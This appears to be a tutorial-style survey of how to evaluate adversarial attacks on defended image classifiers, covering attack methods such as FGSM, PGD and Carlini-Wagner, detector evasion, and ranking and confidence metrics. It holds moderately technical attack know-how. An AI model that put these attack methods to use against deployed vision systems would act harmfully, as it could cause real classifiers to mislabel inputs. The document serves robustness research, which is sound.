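# Evaluating adversarial attacks on defended image classifiers fairly: success rate and label confidence

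## Attacks, defences, success and confidence: the basic terms

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such images, and add that the change is often too small for a person to detect. This is a concern for uses of neural networks such as controlling self-driving cars.

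Developers who believe that a classifier resists adversarial examples can try to prove it, or they can also use attacks as tests and report how often the classifier resists them. Proof is much harder, so most evaluations rely on attacks, and a weak attack makes a weak classifier look strong. Researchers therefore compare attacks with one another, usually by success rate, the share of attacked images that meet a stated success criterion. Evaluations of defences more often report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Both figures count only labels and ignore the scores that determine them.

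### From logits to label confidence

A classifier network ends by giving every class a raw score, its logit, which may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three classes have logits 1, 0.2 and −1.2, their exponentials are 2.72, 1.22 and 0.30, which add up to 4.24. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here the first.

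A classifier's label confidence for a class is the probability it assigns to that class. Softmax guarantees that these values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but it does not guarantee that a class given a confidence of 0.64 is correct 64% of the time.

If an attack raised only the logit of one wrong class, softmax would shrink the probabilities of all the other classes in the same proportion, so their order would not change. The true label (the correct class of the unaltered image) would drop from first place to second and no further. Real attacks change every logit to some extent, and how far the true label falls depends on the attack's objective.

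### Small changes, and how to measure them

An adversarial example has to stay close to the original image. The perturbation budget is the largest change that the evaluator allows, usually measured with one of two norms. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

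The L-infinity and L2 norms permit different changes to an image. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, consists of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. Shifting every value by 8/255, about 3% of the scale, gives an L-infinity change of 0.031 and an L2 change of 1.74. Shifting only one value, by 0.5, gives a change of 0.5 in both norms. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the first change but not the second, which is about sixteen times too large, while an L2 budget of 0.5 allows only the second. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly, so a budget is a convention about what counts as small.

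An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, the target class, and its difficulty depends on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner distinguish a random target, the easiest target for the image and the hardest. In *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, Zhang and Wu (2019) ran a short version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended ResNet-50, a common network. The average L2 change was 0.78 for the easiest target, 1.27 for a random one and 1.99 for the hardest.

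Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase a chosen quantity. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a different network and then tries it on the target. This often works because images that fool one classifier tend to fool others. An attacker who can only query a classifier may train a substitute for this purpose. Evaluators of defences mostly assume white-box access, which Carlini and Wagner call a conservative and realistic assumption.

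### Two families of attack

An attacker wants the classifier to make a confident mistake after only a small change to the image, and usually has to trade one aim against the other. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, sort attacks by how they handle this trade-off. Fixed-budget attacks seek the most confident mistake possible within a set limit on the size of the change, while minimum-norm attacks seek the smallest change that alters the predicted label.

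The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier gives the true label y less probability, and takes a single step that moves every value of the image x by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it computes the gradient afresh and projects the image back into the permitted region, an operation written Π:

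xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

For an L-infinity budget, the projection is a clip, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as the more powerful multi-step form of FGSM. On Zhang and Wu's undefended ResNet-50, the single step of FGSM fooled the network on 80.7% of images, and ten steps of PGD fooled it on all of them. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks. A targeted version instead steps to reduce the loss for the target class. PGD run for a fixed number of steps keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, as far as the budget allows.

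The best-known minimum-norm attack is Carlini and Wagner's. For a change δ to the image it minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second contains a function f, computed from the logits, that is zero or negative exactly when the target class has the highest logit. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and rarely succeeds, while too large a value makes the change bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search for a small value of c that still works, with a full optimisation at each trial. In the basic setting, f only requires the target class to tie with its strongest rival, but a confidence parameter can require a larger margin.

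This takes far more computation than PGD. Zhang and Wu's longer setting used nine trials of 1,000 iterations for each image, compared with ten steps for their PGD. The extra computation makes the change to the image very small, and the altered image tends to fall just across the boundary between two classes.

### Kinds of defended classifier

A defended classifier has been trained, altered or fitted with a detector to resist adversarial examples. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes provable defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee but need a lot of computation, from empirical defences, which need less computation but have no such guarantee.

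**Adversarial training** is the most studied and benchmarked empirical defence. During training, the developer attacks the network, often with PGD, and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting adversarial examples. The network learns to keep its loss low even at the worst point that the attack can find within the budget. *DBLP* (2025), a paper on a rival method, lists the drawbacks: computationally demanding retraining, poor protection against kinds of attack not used in training, and lower accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the clean accuracy of 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 7.6 percentage points below that of undefended networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

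**Input purification** cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. Some purifiers are denoising networks. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes others that use a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. These purifiers add noise to drown out the attacker's perturbation, then use the model to restore a natural-looking image. This needs no retraining and can be placed in front of any classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) names the amount of computation required as a major drawback of diffusion-based purifiers.

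**Randomised smoothing** is a provable defence. It classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most common label. If that label's lead over the others is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain L2 size can alter the result. In practice the system estimates the lead from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

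**Detectors** try to recognise adversarial inputs and reject them. The attacker then has to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Detectors also complicate scoring, because an input can be classified correctly, classified wrongly or refused.

Empirical defences have often failed when tested more closely. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier copy, appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of images. *Keep It Real* concludes that defences often seem more robust than they are when nobody has tested them with strong, tailored attacks.

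### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that makes such claims easier to compare. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and also records any lower accuracy found with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. As of 2 April 2026, the best robust accuracy on its main CIFAR-10 board, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, was 73.71%. That model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), labels 93.68% of clean images correctly. An undefended network on the same board scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

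Larger label sets are harder. The table adds CIFAR-100, with 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean images | Attacks behind the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | AutoAttack and any stronger known attack | RobustBench, 2 April 2026 |
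| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | AutoAttack and any stronger known attack | RobustBench, 3 April 2026 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | AutoAttack only | Bunzel, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | AutoAttack only | Bunzel, 2026 |

The scores in the last two rows are probably a little high. Both belong to MeanSparse, an add-on to adversarially trained networks, and adaptive attacks have lowered its scores on other boards. On the main CIFAR-10 board its score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, and it lost first place. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. Any robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no model on the boards newer than 2024.

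The RobustBench leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop at prediction time, on the grounds that such features often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the classifier much more robust. This rules out randomised smoothing and many purifiers. Because the test is untargeted, the leaderboard records only whether the predicted label is wrong, not where the true label ranks among the classifier's predictions.

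### Two meanings of "over-confident"

The literature uses "over-confident" for two different failings, one of which is the classifier's. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes strong adversarial examples as those that "fool a model with high confidence" while changing the image little. In this sense, an adversarial example is over-confident if the classifier assigns it to the wrong class with more confidence than it usually has on clean images.

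The other failing is the evaluator's. Zhang and Wu warn that "we may be over-confident about the 100% ASR" (attack success rate), meaning that people who see a perfect score can believe an attack has done more than it has.

The three-class example shows that two successful attacks can produce very different confidences. Suppose the first class is the true label, with its confidence of 0.64. One attack raises only the second logit, from 0.2 to 1.1. The confidences become 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, so the predicted label is wrong but the true label is a close second. Another attack moves the logits to −2, 3 and 0, and the confidences become 0.006, 0.947 and 0.047. Both attacks count equally towards the success rate, but the classifier is over-confident only in the second case. The evaluator is more likely to be over-confident about the attack's success in the first case, because a slight disturbance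 might restore the correct answer.

Real attacks differ just as much. Zhang and Wu tested 1,000 ImageNet images that their undefended ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Carlini and Wagner's attack, in the longer setting, and ten-step PGD both reached a 100% success rate. The true label's average rank among the 1,000 classes was 2.6 after Carlini and Wagner's attack and 306.5 after PGD. The comparison was uneven because PGD was untargeted and changed the images much more, and we can't infer from an undefended network how wide the gap would be on a defended one. But a system that passes the classifier's five best guesses to another component would usually still pass on the right answer after Carlini and Wagner's attack and seldom after PGD, even though the two attacks have the same success rate.

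## Deciding what counts as a success

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same classifier and report different success rates because they divided by different totals, aimed at different wrong labels or allowed different amounts of change to the image. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results may, knowingly or not, favour one method. It is best to make them before running any attack.

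### The denominator

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images. The classifier labels 900 of them correctly when they are clean and 550 correctly under an untargeted attack. If the 100 images that it got wrong at the start stay wrong, the attack has spoiled 350 correct labels. The success rate over the correctly classified images is 350/900, or 38.9%. The error rate over all images is 450/1,000, or 45%, because it includes the 100 mistakes that the classifier made without any attack. A reader who knows the clean accuracy can convert one figure into the other:

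robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

In the example, 0.90 × (1 − 0.389) = 0.55.

The choice of denominator can reverse the order of two classifiers, although for two attacks on the same classifier and images it changes only the figures, not their order. Suppose a second classifier labels 700 of the same images correctly when clean and 500 under attack. It labels fewer images correctly than the first classifier both with and without the attack, but it looks more robust because the success rate against it is only 200/700, or 28.6%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so evaluators of defended classifiers should expect cases like this and report both robust accuracy and clean accuracy.

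The denominator of the success rate can differ even within one benchmark. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides untargeted successes by the number of correctly classified images but targeted successes by the total number of images. Under the targeted formula, an image that the classifier already assigned to the target class would count as a success even if the attack left it unchanged.

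Comparing several classifiers raises a further problem, because each one classifies different images correctly. Zhang and Wu kept only images that both of their networks classified correctly, so both were tested on the same images. However, the result covers only images that are fairly easy to classify.

### Targeted or untargeted

Attack papers tend to report targeted results and defence papers untargeted ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that these are the stronger claims for each kind of paper. An attacker who can force a chosen wrong label can also force some wrong label, and a classifier that resists every wrong label also resists any particular one.

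Both habits are reasonable, but they produce figures for two different tasks. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, compared their own attack, BASES, with four others that also learn by querying the classifier. Each attack could make at most 500 queries per image, and BASES made at most 50. These are the success rates against VGG-19, an undefended ImageNet network:

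| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| GFCS | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| ODS | 99.9% | 49.0% |
| BASES | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| TREMBA | 99.7% | 89.2% |
| P-RGF | 93.5% | almost 0% |

A ranking that mixed targeted and untargeted success rates could put ODS (99.9% untargeted) above BASES (95.9% targeted), even though BASES leads by 47 percentage points on the targeted task. The untargeted rates barely separate the top four attacks, since a gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 images is three images. Cai and colleagues accept that untargeted attacks are not challenging when there are many classes. That holds for undefended networks, but untargeted attacks on the best defended ones still fail often enough that one attack can do much better than another.

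A targeted attack can miss its target but still make the classifier choose another wrong class, which counts as a failure by the targeted criterion and a success by the untargeted one. An evaluator who records the final label of every image can compute both rates from one run, although the untargeted rate will probably be lower than an attack designed for that task could achieve. The two rates still belong in separate tables, as in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019).

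### Which target class

Targeted success rates depend heavily on who picks the target. Carlini and Wagner's three cases, which Zhang and Wu also use, are the usual way to describe the choice:

- In the best case, the evaluator tries the attack against every wrong class and reports the easiest one.
- In the average case, the evaluator picks the target at random from the wrong classes.
- In the worst case, the evaluator tries every wrong class and reports the hardest one.

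"Best" here means best for the attacker. An image counts as a best-case success if the attack can reach at least one target, and as a worst-case success only if it can reach all of them.

On Zhang and Wu's undefended ResNet-50, targeted PGD with ten steps succeeded on 99.6% of images in the best case, 88.1% in the average case and 57.1% in the worst case. MIFGSM, a variant that carries momentum from one step to the next, succeeded on 100%, 99.98% and 99.9%. The two attacks' success rates are nearly equal in the best case but more than 40 points apart in the worst. PGD's worst-case rate also varies with the network, and was 87.6% against an undefended DenseNet-121.

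The 99.98% figure also shows why papers need to state the denominator. One attempt on each of 1,000 images cannot produce that figure, so the average case must pool several attempts per image, and the rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

Even randomly chosen targets vary in difficulty depending on the pool they are drawn from. When Zhang and Wu restricted the targets to classes whose names were close in meaning to the true label, PGD's average-case success rate on ResNet-50 was 94.6%, compared with 84.8% for the classes furthest in meaning.

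Trying every wrong class takes a lot of computation, since ImageNet has 999 of them for each image. Cai and colleagues reduced the work by using the classifier's confidences on the clean image to choose an easiest and a hardest target. The easiest was the class with the second-highest confidence, and the hardest was the class with the lowest. As an intermediate case, they used the targets supplied with their images, which came from a 2017 attack competition. Against an undefended DenseNet-121, BASES succeeded on 100% of images with the easiest targets, 100% with the competition's targets and 97% with the hardest. It needed an average of 1.02, 1.64 and 2.20 queries, respectively.

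The test used only 100 images, so the drop to 97% amounts to three failures. The query counts are better evidence that the targets differed in difficulty. The competition's targets were also far from easy, since the classifier gave them an average confidence of about 0.000009 on the clean images, compared with 0.08 for the easiest targets. Confidence on the clean image only predicts which target will be hard, so a "hardest" target chosen this way may not be the true worst case.

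When comparing attacks, it is usually most practical to draw random targets once, save the list and give every attack the same targets. If the success rates on these random targets are all near 100%, harder targets may show differences between the attacks.

### One budget, a typical distance or a whole curve

A fixed-budget attack yields a success rate at that budget. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each image, which is the size of the smallest successful change it found. If nothing limits the size of the change, a working attack should succeed on every image, so the success rate is uninformative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting the mean or median distance for unbounded attacks. Alternatively, evaluators can set and report a threshold, and count any larger change as a failure.

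Mean distances can mislead, because a failed attack has no distance to average. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) averages over successes only. It reports attacks on an ImageNet classifier with a fairly weak defence, adversarial training against FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 95% of the correctly classified images, with a mean L2 change of 6.43. A version that made the perturbation smoother had a mean of 6.22 but succeeded on only 75%. The lower mean doesn't show that the smoother version needs smaller changes, since it may have failed on the harder images.

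The success rate alone can be just as misleading. In the same test, an iterative form of FGSM succeeded on 97% of images, about the same as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but its mean L2 change was 29.9. Part of the difference in L2 change between the two attacks comes from the choice of norm, since iterative FGSM limits the L-infinity size of the change and does not minimize its L2 size.

The median handles failures better, because the evaluator can treat each failure as an infinitely large change and the median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images. If it succeeds on fewer than half, there is no finite median to report, and *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* omits such cases from its plots.

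Any single number can still hide a reversal. Suppose two attacks try to fool a classifier on the same ten images, and the evaluator records the smallest successful L-infinity change in units of 1/255. Attack A needs 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 12, 14, 15 and 16. It is very efficient on six images and poor on the other four. Attack B needs 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. Counting the successes within each budget gives two curves:

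| Budget | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 40% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 30% |
| 6/255 | 60% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

An evaluator who tests only at 4/255 concludes that A is twice as good as B, and one who tests only at 8/255 concludes that B is much better. The ranking also depends on the summary distance used, since A has the smaller median (3 against 5.5) but B has the smaller mean (5.5 against 6.9).

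Curves for real defended classifiers also cross. Dong and colleagues attacked eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with an iterative attack very similar to PGD. They included RSE, which adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions, and Convex, a provable defence. The median smallest change was 0.018 for RSE and 0.016 for Convex, so RSE looks slightly more robust by that measure. But at a budget of 8/255 (0.031), RSE's accuracy was 23.5% and Convex's was 34.3%. RSE starts from a much higher clean accuracy, 86.1% against 66.3%, and loses it faster as the budget grows.

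A crossing between two classifiers' accuracy curves matters only if it falls within the range of budgets an evaluator cares about. Dong and colleagues also found a crossing between two adversarially trained classifiers, TRADES and PGD-AT. TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. Their developers had trained both for a budget of 0.031, so an evaluator concerned only with changes up to that size can ignore this crossing. The curves for RSE and Convex cross below 0.031, within the range that most evaluators care about.

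With a minimum-norm attack, the evaluator can plot the curve of success rate against budget from a single run by counting how many distances fall within each budget. A fixed-budget attack needs repeated runs. Dong and colleagues use binary search to look for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image, keeping the number of attack steps constant. Zhang and colleagues run the attack at a few budgets and keep the smallest successful one for each image, so their curve changes only at those budgets.

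When both families were put on one scale, an L2 version of PGD succeeded on every image against the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, with a mean change of 3.89. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on fewer images and made larger changes on average, even though it is meant to find nearly the smallest change. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its optimiser is partly responsible.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that the curve should be the main tool of robustness evaluation, and warns that real attacks only estimate it. Cinà and colleagues summarise the accuracy curve by the area under it, where a smaller area means a more effective attack. If the curve reaches zero accuracy, that area equals the mean smallest change, so in the ten-image example it favours B and does not show that A is better at small budgets. An evaluator who needs a single figure can still report one, preferably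 at a budget announced in advance and alongside the curve.

### Classifiers with a detector

Against a classifier with a detector, an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector doesn't flag it. A flagged image counts as a failed attack because the system never acts on the wrong label. The system might discard the image or pass it to a person.

A detector that rejected every image would stop every attack, but it would be useless because it would also reject every clean image. Detectors usually give each image a suspicion score and reject those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial examples but also rejects more clean images. A success rate therefore means little until the evaluator has fixed the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean images rejected.

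*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure called SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that reach the target class and evade the detector when its threshold gives a false-positive rate of N%. An SR@5 of 94% means that 94 attacks in 100 succeed against a detector that rejects 5% of clean images. The classifier might assign 94 of the 100 images to the target class while the detector catches none of them, or it could assign all 100 to the target class while the detector catches six. An evaluator who looked only at the labels would report 94% for the first attack and 100% for the second, although both get the same number of wrong labels past the detector.

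Bryniarski and colleagues report SR@5, because many earlier papers on detectors use a 5% false-positive rate, and SR@50, which they regard as an extreme upper bound. At 50%, the detector rejects half of all clean images, which few users would tolerate. SR@50 can still distinguish attacks whose SR@5 scores are nearly equal. In their table for one CIFAR-10 detector, at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, two attacks score 100% and 99.8% on SR@5 but 93% and 50.5% on SR@50. (The accompanying text gives a success rate above 99.9% even at a 50% false-positive rate, which doesn't match the table.) They also plot the detection rate at every false-positive rate, so readers can look up the rate they would tolerate.

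Other classifiers have no separate detector and instead reject any image whose highest label confidence is too low. For these classifiers, the corresponding measure is confidence-thresholded robust error.

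## Measuring where the true label ends up

Several measures describe what an attack did to the rest of the classifier's output, such as how far the true label fell or how confident the classifier became in the wrong one. Almost all of them require only the logits for each image before and after the attack. An evaluator who saves those logits can compute these measures later without rerunning the attack.

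### Where the top k ends

The true-label rank is the position of the true label when the classes are sorted from highest to lowest confidence after the attack. If the rank is 1, an untargeted attack has failed. The top k are the classes ranked 1 to k, so the true label has left the top 5 only if its rank is 6 or more.

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, build their main measure on this convention. Their fooling rate at rank K is the share of images whose original label has left the top K:

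FR@K = (images whose original label now ranks below K-th place) / (all images attacked)

At K = 1 this is the ordinary success rate of an untargeted attack. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same measure but counts a rank of k or more as a success. Taken literally, this would make every attack succeed at k = 1, because no rank is lower than 1. The two definitions give different results when the true label ranks exactly k-th, which can matter a lot for attacks that usually leave it in second or third place.

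Papers also differ on which label they track. Mopuri and colleagues track the label that the classifier gave the clean image, while Zhang, Benz and colleagues track the true label. The two labels are the same if the evaluator attacks only correctly classified images.

### Measures of rank

*FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019) proposes two measures based on the old label, which the classifier predicts on the clean image, and the new label, which it predicts after the attack.

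- **Old label's new rank** (OLNR) is the rank of the old label after the attack. A high value means that the attack removed most of the evidence for the original answer.
- **New label's old rank** (NLOR) is the rank that the new label had on the clean image. A high value means that the classifier originally considered this label unlikely.

Both are averages over the images the attack fooled, whereas the interest class rank (ICR) of Zhang, Benz and colleagues is an average over all images. In an untargeted attack, ICR is the rank of the true label, and a larger number means a stronger attack. In a targeted attack, it is the rank of the target class, and the best possible value is 1.

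Ganeshan and colleagues used their measures to compare four attacks on an ImageNet classifier defended with adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. Every attack had an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Three were versions of PGD with different objectives, and the fourth was FDA, the group's own attack, which disrupts the network's internal features.

| Attack | Success rate | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
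|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, margin loss | 98.29% | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 96.99% | 41.5 | 302.0 |
| FDA | 94.28% | 259.8 | 241.4 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 64.56% | 77.4 | 25.7 |

The order of the attacks differs in each column, and the attack with the highest success rate comes last on both measures of rank. The attacks in the first two rows differ only in their loss. Their success rates are 1.3 points apart, but the old label falls about twenty times as far with the cross-entropy loss. The defence was weak at this budget, with three of the attacks fooling the classifier on more than 94% of images, so the gap could be different on a stronger defence.

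Average ranks, like average distances, can mislead when they include only successful attacks. Over successes alone, the true label's average rank is 25.7 for the attack towards the least likely class and 15.0 for PGD with the margin loss. Most of this difference disappears when failures are included (16.9 against 14.7), because the first attack failed on over a third of the images, leaving the true label at rank 1.

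Rank can also distinguish between attacks that fail on almost every image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples on one undefended ImageNet network and tried them on another. With three losses, the attacks reached the target class on only 0.5%, 1.6% and 3.9% of images. The target class's average rank was 321, 236 and 161 out of 1,000, which shows that the third loss moved images closer to the target class even when the attack failed.

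### How wrong the new label is

The new label's old rank doesn't always match how serious a person would find the mistake. *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a toy poodle. On the clean image, the classifier's first four guesses were dog breeds and its fifth was "seat belt". If an attack changed the label to "seat belt", the new label's old rank would be only 5.

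Mopuri and colleagues therefore also measure how much the old and new labels differ in meaning. They use Wu-Palmer similarity, which compares the positions of two words in a hierarchy of concepts, and count a mistake only if the similarity is below 0.7. This excludes many confusions among the 117 dog breeds in ImageNet. They suggest choosing the threshold according to which mistakes the deployed system can tolerate.

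### Scores borrowed from search engines

A classifier's output is a ranked list, like a search engine's results. Brama and colleagues adapted two scores that researchers use to judge search results. On both, a lower score means a stronger attack.

The **defence reciprocal rank** (DRR) combines the rank r of the true label with the confidence p that the classifier still gives it:

DRR = (1 + p) / (r + 1) if the true label is in the top k, and 0 otherwise

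A true label in first place scores between 1/2 and 1, and one in second place scores between 1/3 and 1/2. Confidence therefore changes the score only within the range set by the rank. After an FGSM attack on the poodle image, "toy poodle" was in second place with a confidence of 0.428, so it scored 1.428/3, or 0.476. After a targeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the label was outside the top 5 and scored 0. If k is 5, a true label in sixth place scores the same as one in last place.

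**Normalised discounted cumulative gain** (NDCG) compares the whole list before and after the attack. The evaluator first gives a relevance to every class that had a confidence of at least 1% on the clean image. These relevances come from the logits and add up to 1, and all other classes get 0. The evaluator then sorts the classes by their confidence after the attack and adds up the contributions of the classes at each position i:

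DCG = Σᵢ (2^relevanceᵢ − 1) / log₂(1 + i)

The NDCG is this sum divided by the same sum for the clean image, so a clean image always scores 1. On the poodle image, "toy poodle" had a relevance of 0.505 and "miniature poodle" 0.495, and the clean sum was 0.677. FGSM only swapped the two labels, which lowered the sum to 0.674 and gave an NDCG of 0.995. Carlini and Wagner's attack moved "toy poodle" to eleventh place and "miniature poodle" to fourth, which lowered the sum to 0.293 and gave an NDCG of 0.43.

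Both attacks produced a wrong label, but the NDCG score after FGSM is almost the same as for an unattacked image. NDCG alone is not enough for an evaluator who cares about the difference between the two breeds. If the true label is the only class above 1% on the clean image, the formula reduces to 1/log₂(1 + r), which gives the same information as the true label's rank, r.

Brama and colleagues also used these scores to measure partial recovery under three defences: adversarial training, reducing colour depth and switching off random network units. A defence that restores the right label with low confidence scores lower on DRR than on top-1 accuracy. However, they tested the defences on adversarial examples made for an undefended VGG-19, so the experiment doesn't show how the defences would perform against an adaptive attack.

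### Measures of confidence

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built DEEPSEC, a platform for testing many attacks and defences with the same set of measures. Three of them use label confidence, and all three are averages over successful adversarial examples:

- **Average confidence of the adversarial class** is the mean confidence in the wrong label that the classifier predicts.
- **Average confidence of the true class** is the mean confidence that remains in the true label.
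- **Noise tolerance** is the mean difference between the highest confidence and the second highest.

The true label's rank and confidence each capture differences that the other misses. A true label in second place may have a confidence of 0.49 or 0.0001, and with 1,000 classes, a true label with a confidence of 0.0001 could be in third place or three-hundredth.

Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. If a developer divides every logit by the same constant, all the confidences change but the ranks stay the same. Average confidences are therefore easier to compare between attacks on one classifier than between classifiers.

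Noise tolerance is only a guess at how much disturbance an adversarial example can withstand, because a gap in confidence is a poor measure of how far the image is from the boundary between two classes. A direct test is to disturb the adversarial images and classify them again. Zhang, Benz and colleagues added random noise to adversarial examples for an undefended ResNet-50. The true label's average rank fell from 753 to 71 for attacks that used the cross-entropy loss, and from 390 to 33 for those that used a margin loss. Cross-entropy still pushed the true label further down the ranking, but the noise reversed most of the effect of both losses. The exact figures deserve some caution, since another table in the same paper gives the margin loss an average rank of 55.5 without added noise, rather than 390.

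### The measures on five invented images

Suppose a classifier with ten classes labels five images correctly, and in each case gives every other class less than 1% confidence. Attacks A and B both succeed on the first four images and fail on the fifth, so both have a success rate of 80%. These are the results for the four successes:

| Attack and image | True-label rank | New label's old rank | Confidence in new label | Confidence in true label | Second-highest confidence |
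|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, image 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A, image 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A, image 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A, image 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| B, image 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B, image 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| B, image 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B, image 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Attack A usually just swaps the first two labels, but on the fourth image it sends the true label to last place. Attack B pushes the true label down moderately every time and makes the classifier much more confident in its mistake. The measures give the following results:

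| Measure | Images counted | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (FR@1) | All five | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| FR@3 | All five | 20% | 60% | B |
| FR@5 | All five | 20% | 0% | A |
| Interest class rank, mean | All five | 3.4 | 3.4 | Equal |
| Interest class rank, median | All five | 2 | 4 | B |
| Old label's new rank | Four successes | 4.0 | 4.0 | Equal |
| New label's old rank | Four successes | 3.0 | 4.0 | B |
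| DRR, k = 5 | Four successes | 0.36 | 0.21 | B |
| NDCG, whole list | Four successes | 0.55 | 0.44 | B |
| Confidence of adversarial class | Four successes | 0.53 | 0.89 | B |
| Confidence of true class | Four successes | 0.33 | 0.01 | B |
| Noise tolerance | Four successes | 0.15 | 0.84 | B |

The mean ranks are equal only because of A's one extreme result, while the median shows how the attacks usually differ. But if the system passes its top five predictions to another component, FR@5 is the relevant measure instead, and only A ever removes the true label from those five.

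### Zhang and Wu's comparison

Zhang and Wu's full results for an undefended ResNet-50 include how often the true label remained in the top k after each attack. In these results, 9×30 and 9×1000 refer to the short and long settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Attack | Average rank as printed | Success rate | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 9×30 | 20.4 | 99.9% | 36.9% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% |
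| Carlini and Wagner, 9×1000 | 2.6 | 100% | 71.9% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
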